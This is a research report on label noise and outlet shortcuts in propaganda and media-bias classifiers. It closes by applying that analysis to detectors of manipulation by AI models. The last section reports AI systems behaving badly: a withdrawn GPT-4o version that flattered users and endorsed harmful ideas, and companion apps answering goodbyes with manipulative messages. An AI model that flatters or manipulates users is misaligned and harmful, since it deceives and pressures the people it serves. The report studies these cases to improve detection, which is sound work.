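This result counts in favour of training on outlet labels, since something the classifier learned from them carried over to individual articles from new outlets. It's less clear what the classifier learned, because Kiesel and colleagues don't report how often the article labels in the test set differ from the outlet's rating. If the two rarely differ, a classifier could reach 72.9% by recognising traits that partisan outlets share.

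One reason for the lower score on outlet labels could be that many of those labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier judges a share $a$ of articles correctly, and the outlet label is correct for a share $c$. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the classifier agrees with the outlet label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$s = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

With $a = 0.729$ and $s = 0.608$, $c$ is about 0.74. Wrong labels could therefore explain the whole gap if they affected about 26% of the articles. The winning team's two scores give 28%. Both estimates are much higher than the 3.11% that Baly and colleagues found for political leaning, and they are probably too high, because part of the gap has another cause. The organisers had removed unclear cases from the article-labelled set, which made it easier.

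Tintin's scores don't fit this account, because no value of $c$ can turn 65.6% on article labels into 70.6% on outlet labels. If the two test sets are comparable, Tintin's classifier must have used something that correlates with an outlet's rating and not with the content of the article.

After the deadline, Saleh and colleagues added more of Proppy's features one family at a time. They measured accuracy on the 645 article labels and on the 150,000 public articles set aside for validation, which have outlet labels.

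| Features | Article labels | Outlet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| Word n-grams, reweighted by how well they separate the classes | 69.6% | 57.1% |
| + character 3-grams | 74.0% | 54.8% |
| + left and right bias words | 75.2% | 54.5% |
| + 18 word lists | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| + vocabulary richness | 75.8% | 50.9% |
| + readability | 76.0% | 51.6% |

One column mostly rises while the other falls. Saleh and colleagues attribute this to noise in the outlet labels, but the simple kind of noise in the formula can't cause it. As long as more than half the outlet labels are right, a classifier that gets better at judging articles should also agree with the outlet labels more often, though the increase should be smaller.

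A likelier cause is the tuning. The team chose the scaling of each feature family to suit the 645 article labels, and in doing so seems to have steered the classifier away from whatever predicts an outlet's rating. By the last row, a classifier trained on 600,000 outlet labels was barely better than a coin toss at predicting the outlet labels of new articles. The tuning also flatters the left-hand column, since the same 645 articles served for choosing the settings and for measuring the result. (Never flagging anything would score 63% there.)

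### Filtering outlet labels

Some researchers have tried to keep the large set and throw out its bad labels. Ruan, Mac Namee and Dong (2021), in *Pseudo-labelling Enhanced Media Bias Detection*, took the winning team's model and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the model on the articles with article labels.
2. Have it predict a label, called a pseudo-label, for the articles with outlet labels.
3. Keep only articles for which the pseudo-label and the outlet label agree, and from these take the ones the model is most confident about.
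4. Train the model again on both sets together.

Accuracy on the hidden article labels rose from 82.2% to 83.1%, which is six more correct answers on 628 articles. The 95% margin of error for each score is about three points, and Ruan and colleagues report a single result, so the gain could be luck. They also don't test ordinary pseudo-labelling, which has no agreement check, so even a real gain might not come from the outlet labels.

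Three teams had already tried a similar filter during the competition. They trained a model on article labels and discarded the outlet-labelled articles that it misclassified. Their final scores were 79.1%, 75.8% and 74.2%, though their systems differed in many other ways.

A more basic limit of this kind of filtering is that it removes the exceptions that Kiesel's group considered most informative. When a partisan outlet publishes a plain report and the model correctly recognises it as plain, the two labels disagree, and the filter discards the report instead of correcting its label. The remaining articles are a cleaner set of typical examples, in which an outlet's style still correlates with its partisanship. Filtered outlet data may therefore help a model that already has article labels to learn from, but it doesn't supply the correctly labelled exceptions that outlet labels lack.

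### Experts who marked 18 techniques

A yes-or-no label on an article doesn't show which parts of the text justify it. For their 2019 corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators mark each passage that uses one of 18 persuasion techniques. The list includes most of the familiar devices, such as name calling, appeal to fear and bandwagon, as well as others like whataboutism, which answers a criticism with a charge of hypocrisy. The researchers left out card stacking and any other technique that a reader can't judge from the article alone.

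Two annotators marked each article independently, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on a final version. Before these meetings, agreement within the two pairs of annotators was 0.30 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators differed mostly because one had overlooked something, and less often because they disagreed about which technique it was. Of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had marked, 53% were kept after discussion. So even a trained reader working alone misses many passages and marks many others that are rejected on review.

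The final corpus has 7,485 marked passages. Loaded language (2,547) and name calling (1,294) make up about half of them. Only 17 passages are marked as bandwagon and 15 as straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's claim).

The corpus has 372 articles from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check flags as propagandistic and 79 from 36 outlets that it doesn't. Comparing how often each technique appears in the two groups would show how much we can learn about a text from its outlet's label. Da San Martino and colleagues give totals only for the whole corpus. The corpus is public, so anyone could do the count, but it would have to allow for length, because the articles from flagged outlets average 973 words and the others 635.

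The published totals do allow a rough bound on how many articles in each group use loaded language. The paper reports 6.7 uses per article. The average over all 451 articles would be 5.6, so the figure seems to cover only the articles that contain any, which makes about 380 of them. Only 372 articles come from flagged outlets, so at least a few from the unflagged group must use loaded language. Even if all 79 articles in the unflagged group did, so would at least 80% of those from flagged outlets. Loaded language is thus very common in the flagged group, but the totals don't show whether it's any rarer in the unflagged group.

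### How much Proppy's score reveals about techniques

*Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* gives some indirect evidence. Its detector predicts whether a sentence contains any of the 18 techniques. One of the detector's features is the Proppy score of the whole article, on the assumption that a propagandistic article has more propagandistic sentences. The others describe the sentence's position, its similarity to the title, its stance towards the title, its grammatical structure and its sentiment.

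To see which features mattered, the researchers removed them one after another until only Proppy's score was left.

| Features in use | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.97 | 73.27 | 52.55 |
| Without position | 40.87 | 73.17 | 52.45 |
| Also without similarity to title | 40.85 | 70.87 | 51.83 |
| Also without stance | 40.07 | 69.62 | 50.86 |
| Also without grammatical structure | 37.85 | 61.54 | 46.87 |
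| Also without sentiment (Proppy's score alone) | 30.53 | 77.69 | 43.83 |

Proppy's score alone has an F1 of 43.83, compared with 52.55. That is only 2.3 points above the 41.5 that a program would get by flagging every sentence, since 1,040 of the 3,967 test sentences contain a technique. Adding sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning, raised the full detector's F1 to 61.34, although nobody had trained the embeddings on propaganda.

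The comparison is a little unfair to Proppy, because every sentence in an article gets the same score, so the score can't show which sentences contain propaganda. The precision and recall imply that about 30.5% of sentences contained a technique in the articles Proppy flagged, compared with about 17.6% in the rest. So the techniques are more common in articles with high scores.

That still doesn't show that Proppy detects techniques. Of the 372 articles from flagged outlets in this corpus, 345 come from the ten flagged outlets in Proppy's own corpus. If those outlets use more techniques than others, a classifier that only recognised those outlets would produce the same pattern. Testing the score on outlets Proppy wasn't trained on would help settle this, as would checking whether higher-scoring articles within a single outlet contain more techniques. The ablation also never removes only Proppy's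 score, so it doesn't show whether the score adds anything to the other features.

### Language models as annotators

A large language model can judge an article for very little money, which raises the question of whether anyone still needs outlet labels.

On the SemEval-2019 articles, prompting a language model seems to work less well than training a classifier on the article labels. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a codebook that defines hyperpartisan news and gives rules and examples. With no training on the task, Llama reached an F1 of 81.0 on the 628 test articles, about the same as the competition's winner. RoBERTa-large, trained on the 645 article labels, reached 86.5. Llama's F1 also varied widely with the prompt. It was 75.1 with one labelled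 example in the prompt and 58.7 with ten.

*Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (Mohan, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy of 92.62% for a classifier built on numerical representations of the articles from Llama 4. Mohan also left out the outlet-labelled articles, which he considered too noisy. But his figure comes from cross-validation, which uses each of the 645 public articles for training in some rounds and testing in another, so the same outlets can appear in both the training and test data. The hidden test is harder. Drissi and colleagues' larger BERT model fell from 86.1% on held-back public articles to 75.1% on the hidden ones, although differences in class balance and the choice of the best settings probably account for some of the drop.

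Naming the propaganda techniques in an article is harder than judging the article as a whole. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) used a later version of the expert-marked corpus, with 536 articles and 14 techniques, and asked 17 models to list the techniques in each article. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 of 63.62. DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the experts' labels, scored almost the same, at 63.18. Creanga and colleagues present both as improvements on the best score from a 2020 competition, which was about 62. But systems in that competition received the marked passages and only had to name the technique in each, so the scores aren't comparable.

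Gemini's F1 was 94 for loaded language, 29 for the black-and-white fallacy (presenting two options as the only ones) and 18 for bandwagon. If loaded language is as common here as in the 2019 corpus, the 94 is only slightly better than the score of about 91 that a program would get by always answering "loaded language". Asking the models to explain their answers sometimes made them name too many techniques. When asked to explain, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the techniques that the experts had marked, but only 37% of those it named were right.

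Language models can also rely on shortcuts without being trained on outlet labels. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova et al., 2026) tested four fairly small models on tweets about the war in Ukraine. Before fine-tuning, the models often labelled tweets as propaganda if they mentioned the war alongside words like "Nazi", even when the tweets were reporting or criticising such talk. Fine-tuning on 210 tweets labelled by people greatly reduced this error and raised F1 in all 16 combinations of model, label scheme and prompt, by 1 to 47 points.

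The human labels in that experiment were not very reliable. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 under one scheme and 0.31 under another that required them to judge the intent behind a tweet. Stähelin and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model suggested labels and people checked them, which saved time and raised agreement. The higher agreement is hard to interpret because people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to give the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

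Agreement can be very high when the material is clear-cut. Jose and colleagues trained a detector on article labels and compared its judgments with those of three people on articles that Llama 3.1 had written either as propaganda or as ordinary news. Cohen's kappa was between 0.86 and 0.97. An article written to order as propaganda is probably much easier to classify than one from a real newsroom.

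These results make outlet labels hard to justify as training data when a few hundred article labels, or even a careful prompt, do better. Human readers are still needed, because every score above was measured against human labels, and training on human labels usually beat prompting. The models in these experiments were mostly small or more than a year old, so newer ones may well close the gap between prompting and training.

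Using a prompted model could also reintroduce the influence of the outlet's reputation. Its training data includes text about many outlets, and an article often names the outlet that published it. The codebooks by Maggini and colleagues even list source credibility among the features to consider. A simple check would be to give the model the same article twice, once under a flagged outlet's name and once under a trusted outlet's name, and see whether the verdict changes.

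## Training methods meant to remove the outlet signal

A classifier can often identify the outlet that published an article even after the outlet's name is removed. Baly and colleagues deleted the names of authors and outlets from their AllSides articles, then trained BERT to predict which of 73 outlets had published each one. It was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 10.21% for always guessing the outlet with the most articles.

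Researchers also hide the outlet's name when they test large language models. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), GPT models and human participants judged the political leaning of articles from the same collection without seeing the name, so that prior knowledge of an outlet wouldn't influence their judgement. This may work for people, but BERT's 80.12% suggests that it is a weak safeguard for a model, especially one whose training data may include the same articles with the name attached.

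The sources an article quotes can also bring in knowledge about outlets. Verhoeven and colleagues gave masked articles to two models that write out their reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner. The reasoning often referred to the reputations of publishers quoted in the text. The two models had MCCs of 0.46 and 0.52 on a sample of 28,000 articles, compared with 0.41 for a much smaller model trained on outlet labels. Verhoeven and colleagues think these scores probably overstate how well the models generalise.

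### Fewer features, more outlets, matched topics

For a classifier that counts n-grams, a cruder remedy is to drop every n-gram that occurs in only a few articles. Whether this removes an outlet's footer depends on the outlet's share of the corpus. Potthast and colleagues dropped n-grams found in fewer than 10% of their articles. With only nine outlets, the average one supplied 11%, so its footer would survive. In QProp the same cut-off would remove the footer of freedomoutpost.com, which supplies 3% of the articles. A better rule would be to keep an n-gram only if several outlets use it. But this would not remove traits that many flagged outlets share, and neither rule can be applied to BERT, which has no list of n-grams to prune.

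Adding outlets makes it harder for a classifier to fit the labels by learning each outlet separately. Da San Martino and colleagues describe QProp, which has ten propaganda outlets, as a response to TSHP-17 having only two. Verhoeven and colleagues, whose corpus has 488 outlets, tested how much their classifier depended on having seen each one. They trained it 15 times on articles from 2021, leaving each outlet out of five runs. For most outlets, the classifier's confidence in the correct label changed little when the outlet was left out, so other outlets seem to have been adequate substitutes. Most of the largest drops in confidence were for big outlets labelled "reliable", including the BBC and CBS News.

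The added outlets also have to include the types that the classifier will be used on. Verhoeven and colleagues' classifier lost 0.10 in MCC on ordinary unseen outlets. It lost 0.19 when they kept all left-leaning outlets out of training and tested on those, and 0.37 when they did the same with right-leaning outlets. So even a classifier trained on hundreds of outlets can do poorly on a type of outlet missing from its training data.

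Matching topics across classes keeps a classifier from relying on words such as "vaccines" and "syria", which indicate a label only because one side writes about them more. Baly and colleagues' corpus does this unusually well, because it covers its 109 topics from the left, center and right. Faye and colleagues also chose mainstream articles by date and by keywords about the war in Ukraine, to match those from the propaganda outlets. Neither step hides the outlet, because two newspapers can report the same event in recognisably different house styles. BERT identified outlets with 80.12% accuracy in a corpus with matched topics.

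### BERT on 12 new outlets

Baly and colleagues had therefore taken several of the simpler precautions before they trained anything. Their task was to label each article left, center or right. They used the same 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, for both a random split and an outlet-disjoint split. The training and validation data included the other 5,470 articles from those outlets in the random split, but none in the outlet-disjoint split. Because the test articles were the same, a lower score on the outlet-disjoint split can't be due to harder articles, as it could in the QProp comparison.

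They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older and much smaller type of neural network. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new outlets | Macro F1, random split | Macro F1, new outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 41.67% | 41.67% | 19.61 | 19.61 |
| LSTM | 66.17% | 32.30% | 65.50 | 31.51 |
| BERT | 79.83% | 36.75% | 80.19 | 35.53 |

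BERT's accuracy fell 43 points on the 12 new outlets, below that of a program that gives every article the same label. Its macro F1 was still higher than that program's, because it found some articles of each class. The random split's training set was about 17% larger, which can hardly explain such a large drop. BERT still had many ways to recognise outlets after names were deleted and topics matched, and what it had learned about them was useless or misleading on the new ones.

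### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the outlet, and uses its success as a signal of what to remove. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of images. Baly and colleagues adapted it to news as follows:

1. An encoder, either BERT or the LSTM, turns the article into a vector (a list of numbers).
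2. One classifier predicts the article's leaning from the vector.
3. Another classifier predicts the outlet from the same vector.
4. Training adjusts the outlet classifier to make its predictions as accurate as possible.
5. Training adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the vector becomes less useful for predicting the outlet but stays useful for predicting the leaning.

The encoder's objective is to minimise

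$$L_{\text{leaning}} - \lambda L_{\text{outlet}}$$

where each $L$ is a classifier's loss, which is high when its predictions are poor. The minus sign means that the encoder benefits when the outlet classifier does badly. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Suppose a change to the encoder raises the leaning loss by 0.05 and the outlet loss by 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the total changes by 0.05 − 0.07 = −0.02, so training favours the change. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the total rises by 0.02 and training avoids it.

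Baly and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0, which switches the method off, to 1. The best was 0.7.

### Triplet training

Triplet training works on the distances between vectors. Each training example consists of three articles on the same topic:

- The anchor might be a left-leaning article on immigration from outlet A.
- The positive example has the same leaning but a different outlet, such as a left-leaning article on immigration from outlet B.
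- The negative example has the same outlet but a different leaning, such as a right-leaning article on immigration from outlet A.

An encoder that has learned house style will place the two articles from outlet A close together. The triplet loss penalises this:

$$L = \max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

Here $D(a,p)$ and $D(a,n)$ are the distances from the anchor to the positive and negative examples, and $\epsilon$ is a margin. If the margin is 1, the positive example is at distance 3 and the negative one is at distance 1, the loss is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Training then moves the vectors until, say, the distances are 1 and 2.5. Now 1 − 2.5 + 1 is negative, so the loss is zero and this triplet causes no further changes.

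Baly and colleagues trained the encoder on 35,017 such triplets, then trained it together with a classifier in the ordinary way to predict each article's leaning.

### How large the gains are

Both methods improved BERT's results on the 12 new outlets. The last two columns of the table were calculated for this report from the paper's figures for mean absolute error, which counts confusing left with right as an error of 2 and any other mistake as 1.

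| BERT's training | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Errors involving center | Left-right confusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.75% | 35.53 | about 36% | about 27% |
| Adversarial | 46.22% | 43.87 | about 49% | about 5% |
| Triplet | 51.41% | 48.26 | about 46% | about 2% |

Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy by 9.47 points, and triplet training raised it by 14.66. (The paper's text gives 14.12 for triplet training, which is the LSTM's gain.) Both gains are substantial, but even with triplet training BERT still misclassified nearly half the articles, and its accuracy was 28 points lower than on the random split.

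Most of the change is in the left-right confusions, which almost disappeared, while errors involving the center became more common. Perhaps the encoder had learned what left-wing articles have in common across outlets, and likewise for right-wing articles. The classifier may instead just have answered "center" more often when the evidence was weak. Baly and colleagues don't report how often each version gave each answer, so it's hard to tell.

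The size of the gains is also uncertain. Baly and colleagues trained each version only once, and each test outlet supplies 8.3% of the test articles, so the whole gain could come from a switch from mostly wrong to mostly right answers on two outlets. The adversarial figure of 46.22% also isn't a possible score on 1,200 articles, since 554 correct answers give 46.17% and 555 give 46.25%.

In *Disentangling Structure and Style*, Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023) found that the published data files differed significantly from the description in Baly's paper, so they built their own split. They also merged outlets that appeared under more than one name, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", so that no outlet would be on both sides of the split. They trained ordinary BERT 20 times and tested it on two separate sets of 12 unseen outlets. Its macro F1 averaged 41.65 on one set and 51.28 on the other.

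The choice of test outlets accounts for this 9.6-point difference, which is larger than the 8.3 points of macro F1 that BERT gained from adversarial training. Ordinary BERT's 51.28 is also higher than the 48.26 that Baly's version reached after triplet training, although the training sets differed. Baly's gains are still real, since all their versions were tested on the same 12 outlets, but the gains could be much smaller or larger on another 12.

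### Adding information instead

Adversarial and triplet training are meant to remove information about the outlet from the vector. Another approach is to give the classifier a better signal to use.

Hong and colleagues reasoned that outlets differ in wording but share the conventions of news writing, such as putting the main point first. Their model turns each sentence into a vector, estimates which sentences contain the main points by comparing them with the headline, and links the other sentences to the ones they support. Its macro F1 was 47.51 and 52.47 on the two sets of new outlets, 5.9 and 1.2 points higher than BERT's. The gap between the two sets was 5.0 points, compared with 9.6 for BERT, so the model's performance depended less on which outlets were in the test. But it needed a lot of training data, and with only 1,000 articles it scored nearly 7 points below BERT on the second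 set.

The hybrid classifier in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, which adds genre, topic and persuasion techniques to the text, did no better on new outlets than flagging every article would. Faye and colleagues also ran two harder tests in which they divided the mainstream outlets differently. In the first, they trained on left-leaning outlets and tested on right-leaning ones. In the second, they trained on outlets with high credibility ratings and tested on ones with lower ratings. No version of the classifier beat flagging every article in these tests, so the experiments don't show that the added information helps.

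Adding genre as a separate input is also risky, because it makes a shortcut that was already strong in that corpus easier to use. Faye and colleagues found that, in the credibility test, their classifier relied more on persuasion techniques than on the text. This result is not encouraging, because the classifier's predictions were no better than flagging everything.

#### Twitter biographies

Baly and colleagues got their largest improvement by adding information about the outlet. For each outlet, they collected the Twitter biographies of up to 1,000 followers, turned each biography into a vector, and attached the average of these vectors to every article from the outlet. They did the same with the outlet's Wikipedia page.

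| Input (new outlets) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article, ordinary BERT | 36.75% | 35.53 |
| Article, BERT with triplet training | 51.41% | 48.26 |
| Wikipedia page only | 41.86% | 41.39 |
| Twitter biographies only | 62.69% | 60.30 |
| Biographies and article, ordinary BERT | 63.12% | 60.42 |
| Biographies and article, BERT with triplet training | 72.00% | 64.29 |

A classifier that used only the biographies was more accurate than every version that used only the article. Because the biographies contain nothing from the article, this classifier must give all 100 test articles from an outlet the same label. Its accuracy of 62.69% probably means that it labeled seven or eight of the 12 outlets correctly. Adding ordinary BERT's representation of the article raised accuracy by only 0.43 points, while adding the triplet-trained representation raised it by 9.31. This gain is better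 evidence for triplet training than the method's accuracy without the biographies, because it shows that the triplet-trained vector contained useful information that the biographies did not.

The 72.00% accuracy is good for predicting an outlet's leaning and could be useful for sorting unfamiliar websites, but it's less impressive for judging individual articles. Only 3.11% of the articles in the corpus are labelled differently from their outlet, so a program that looked up the outlet's leaning would be about 97% accurate. The 1,080 exceptions are the informative articles, because such a program would get all of them wrong. Baly and colleagues don't report accuracy on these articles separately, which would have been the most direct test of whether their methods worked.

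### Why complete independence would defeat the purpose

Suppose that adversarial training succeeded completely, so that the vector $Z$ contained no information about the outlet $O$. If the labels are outlet labels, the classifier would then be unable to predict them at all. An outlet label is $Y = r(O)$, the outlet's rating, so the probability of a label given the vector is the total probability of the outlets with that rating:

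$$P(Y=y \mid Z) = \sum_{o:\, r(o)=y} P(O=o \mid Z) = \sum_{o:\, r(o)=y} P(O=o) = P(Y=y)$$

The middle step uses the assumption that knowing the vector doesn't change the probability of any outlet. Knowing the vector therefore doesn't change the probability of any label either, so the classifier can do no better than always guess the most common label. The two parts of the adversarial objective conflict directly, and $\lambda$ only sets the trade-off between them.

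Article labels help little if they nearly always match the outlet's leaning. A prediction from a vector that is independent of the outlet can be right only if it matches the outlet's leaning or the article's label is an exception to that leaning. The share of predictions that match can't exceed the share of articles whose outlets have the most common leaning, and at most 3.11% of Baly's articles are exceptions. About 37% of the articles are right-leaning, the most common label, so full independence would limit accuracy on the whole corpus to roughly 40%. BERT's accuracy after triplet training was 51.41%, which is above the equivalent limit for the 12 test outlets unless exceptions were unusually common there, so its vectors must still have contained information about the outlets.

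A more coherent aim is independence within each class. Take two flagged outlets, A and B, and two trusted ones, C and D. Full independence requires articles from all four to look alike to the classifier, which makes it impossible to separate the flagged pair from the trusted pair. Independence within each class requires only that A's articles look like B's and that C's look like D's:

$$P(Z \mid O=o,\ Y=y) = P(Z \mid Y=y)$$

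One way to train an encoder to remove the outlet signal would be to restrict the outlet classifier to outlets with the same label as the article. Training would then not reward the encoder for removing the difference between the classes.

Even this doesn't guarantee that the classifier has learned anything about propaganda, because the condition limits what information remains in the vector but not how the encoder arrived at it. An encoder could recognise all four outlets by their footers and output only "flagged" or "trusted". It would satisfy the condition perfectly, since its output wouldn't reveal whether a flagged article came from A or B, but it would be useless on a fifth outlet. An encoder that counts opinion pieces could also come close to satisfying the condition if A and B publish equally many.

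Triplet training is impossible if every article has its outlet's label, because the negative example must come from the same outlet as the anchor but have a different label. In Baly's corpus, every triplet needs at least one of the 1,080 articles whose labels differ from their outlet's, because the anchor and the negative example can't both match the leaning of the outlet they share. The 35,017 triplets must therefore have used each of these articles at least 32 times on average. The method's success depended on this small group of articles. Kiesel and colleagues considered articles of this kind the most informative for recognising hyperpartisan news.

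Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, had only outlet labels when they tried unsuccessfully to train on the distances between outlets. Their result fits the argument, but the attempt was preliminary and could have failed for many other reasons.

### Outlet labels as a first stage

Outlet labels may still be useful for pre-training, as Verhoeven and colleagues suggest for misinformation. They expect that training first on a large, varied corpus with outlet labels would make a model more robust, but that the model would still need training on a small set of precise labels afterwards. The outlet labels in their corpus carry some information about individual articles. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles, chosen to cover different types of outlet, and judged 30 of them non-credible. Twenty-six of the 30 came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as questionable or as promoting conspiracies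 and pseudoscience.

*Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank et al., 2021) tested this two-stage approach on biased wording. BABE contains 3,700 sentences from 14 US outlets. Five trained annotators judged each sentence, and eight judged a subset of 1,700. They labelled about 40 sentences an hour, at a total cost of roughly €10,000. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, but higher than the 0.21 that crowd workers had reached on the subset.

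For the first stage, Spinde and colleagues collected 128,748 headlines on controversial topics. They labelled the headlines by outlet, marking the 45,605 from partisan outlets as biased and the 83,143 from outlets with high journalistic standards as neutral. They trained the model on these headlines for one pass, then on BABE. The table gives macro F1 for predicting the annotators' labels.

| Model and sentences | BABE only | Outlet labels, then BABE |
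|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1,700 sentences | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa, 1,700 sentences | 77.5 | 79.8 |
| BERT, 3,700 sentences | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| RoBERTa, 3,700 sentences | 79.9 | 79.9 |

On the full collection, pre-training raised BERT's score by 1.5 points and did not raise RoBERTa's. The standard errors range from 1.1 to 2.3 points, so even the largest gain could be due to chance. The gains were slightly larger on the smaller set, which would make sense if outlet labels help most when human labels are scarce, but the figures are too imprecise to confirm this.

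It's also unclear where any gain comes from. Spinde and colleagues didn't try pre-training on the same headlines without the labels, which could have helped just by exposing the model to more news. They made sure that no text appeared in both collections, but they don't describe a split that kept the outlets separate. If BABE's biased sentences are concentrated in a few of its 14 outlets, a model that learned to recognise partisan outlets from their headlines would score higher without being any better at detecting biased wording. Keeping the test outlets out of both training stages would rule this out.

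*To Bias or Not to Bias* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2025) offers little evidence on whether it helps to train on outlet labels before BABE. It reports a macro F1 of 92.57 for a RoBERTa model trained directly on BABE and 83.63 for one trained first on Wikipedia edits made to remove bias, a stage that didn't involve outlet labels. The 92.57 is also hard to accept, since Spinde's group got 79.9 by training RoBERTa directly on the same sentences. Ghosh and colleagues write that they trained their model on the full collection and then evaluated it by cross-validation. If they tested that finished model without retraining it for each round, it had already been trained on every test sentence and its label.

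## Detectors trained on labels taken from which model wrote the text

Training a detector of manipulation by AI models also requires labelled texts, and reading thousands of conversations to label them is as slow as reading thousands of articles. But researchers can know which model wrote a conversation without reading it. If they believe that one model manipulates people and another doesn't, they can label every text from the first "manipulative" and every text from the second "clean".

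A model-derived label is one that a text gets only because of which AI model, or which version of it, wrote it. If $m(t)$ is the model that wrote text $t$, and $r$ gives the rating of a model, the label is

$$y(t) = r(m(t))$$

Labeling text by which model wrote it works the same way as labeling articles by outlet. A detector can therefore use anything in the text that identifies the model as a shortcut, just as a propaganda classifier can use an outlet's footer.

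### Three ways such labels arise

| What decides the label | The two classes | What a detector could learn instead of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Texts from a model known or trained to manipulate, and texts from an ordinary model | The writing habits of one model |
| Instruction | Texts from one model, told to manipulate in some cases and to be neutral in others | Traces of the instruction |
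| Version | Texts from an older version of a model and from a newer, supposedly safer one | Anything else that changed between the versions |

Labelling text by which model wrote it has the same problem as labelling articles by outlet. If only one model in the training set is manipulative, "is manipulative" and "comes from this model" are the same label, just as "is propaganda" and "comes from the Activist Report" were in Rashkin's training data.

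Labelling replies by model version can cause the same problem. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, an episode that *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites as an example of unintended influence. A dataset could label that version's replies manipulative and its replacement's replies clean. If the replacement also wrote shorter answers or used fewer bullet points, a detector could fit the labels by measuring length or counting bullet points.

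Labelling texts by the instruction the model was given only partly repeats the problem. This section counts a model running under a particular instruction as a version of that model. A detector cannot separate the classes by recognising the underlying model, because the same model wrote both. But the label still describes how the text was produced, and nobody has checked whether the text itself is manipulative.

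### How many of the labels are wrong

Suppose careful readers would find manipulation in 30% of model A's conversations and 5% of model B's, and a training set has 1,000 conversations from each. Every conversation from A is labeled "manipulative" and every conversation from B is labeled "clean".

| | Manipulative, according to readers | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (label: manipulative) | 300 | 700 |
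| Model B (label: clean) | 50 | 950 |

Only 300 of the 1,000 "manipulative" labels are right, a precision of 30%. Recall is 86% (300/350), but only because most of the manipulation came from A. The labels are wrong for 750 of the 2,000 conversations, while labeling every conversation clean would produce only 350 errors.

A detector that recognises model A by its style would match all 2,000 labels, but its F1 against the readers' judgements would be 44. A perfect detector of manipulation would also have an F1 of 44 against the model-derived labels, since it would flag 300 conversations from A and 50 from B. As in the earlier example of two outlets and a footer, a detector would score higher on these labels by learning the shortcut than by detecting manipulation.

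The precision of the "manipulative" label always equals the share of A's conversations that are manipulative, however many of them the researchers collect. Real rates can be well below 100% even for systems with a bad record. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) measured how often companion apps answered a user's goodbye with a manipulative message, such as one that plays on the fear of missing out:

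| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The figures for the first five apps come from 200 replies each. Labelling every reply from those apps manipulative and every reply from Flourish clean would give 100% recall and 37.4% precision. Precision would probably be lower for whole conversations, because a companion app gains the most from pressuring users when they say goodbye.

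### How easily a classifier can tell models apart

A detector can use the source model as a shortcut only if it can tell different models' texts apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify the model that wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier built on a language model on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the other 1,000.

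The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All five models had answered the same prompts, so differences in what they were asked can't explain the result. To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
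| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with all other text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Paraphrasing and translation removed surprisingly little of the information about which model wrote a response, so a detector could still learn plenty from a training set that had been entirely paraphrased. But each classifier was trained on the same kind of altered text it was tested on, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on the original responses would work on paraphrased ones.

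Even a logistic regression on single words and word pairs, similar to the propaganda classifiers that Rashkin's and Barrón-Cedeño's groups used, reached 85.5%. Its strongest clues included "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. These words and phrases are like an outlet's house style and have nothing to do with manipulation.

#### Versions and specially trained models

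Sun's group didn't compare older and newer releases. Their closest test compared four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, which a classifier identified with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Telling the 7-billion-parameter model from the same model before its training as an assistant was much easier, at 96.8%. So two versions may be hard or easy to tell apart, depending on what the developer changed.

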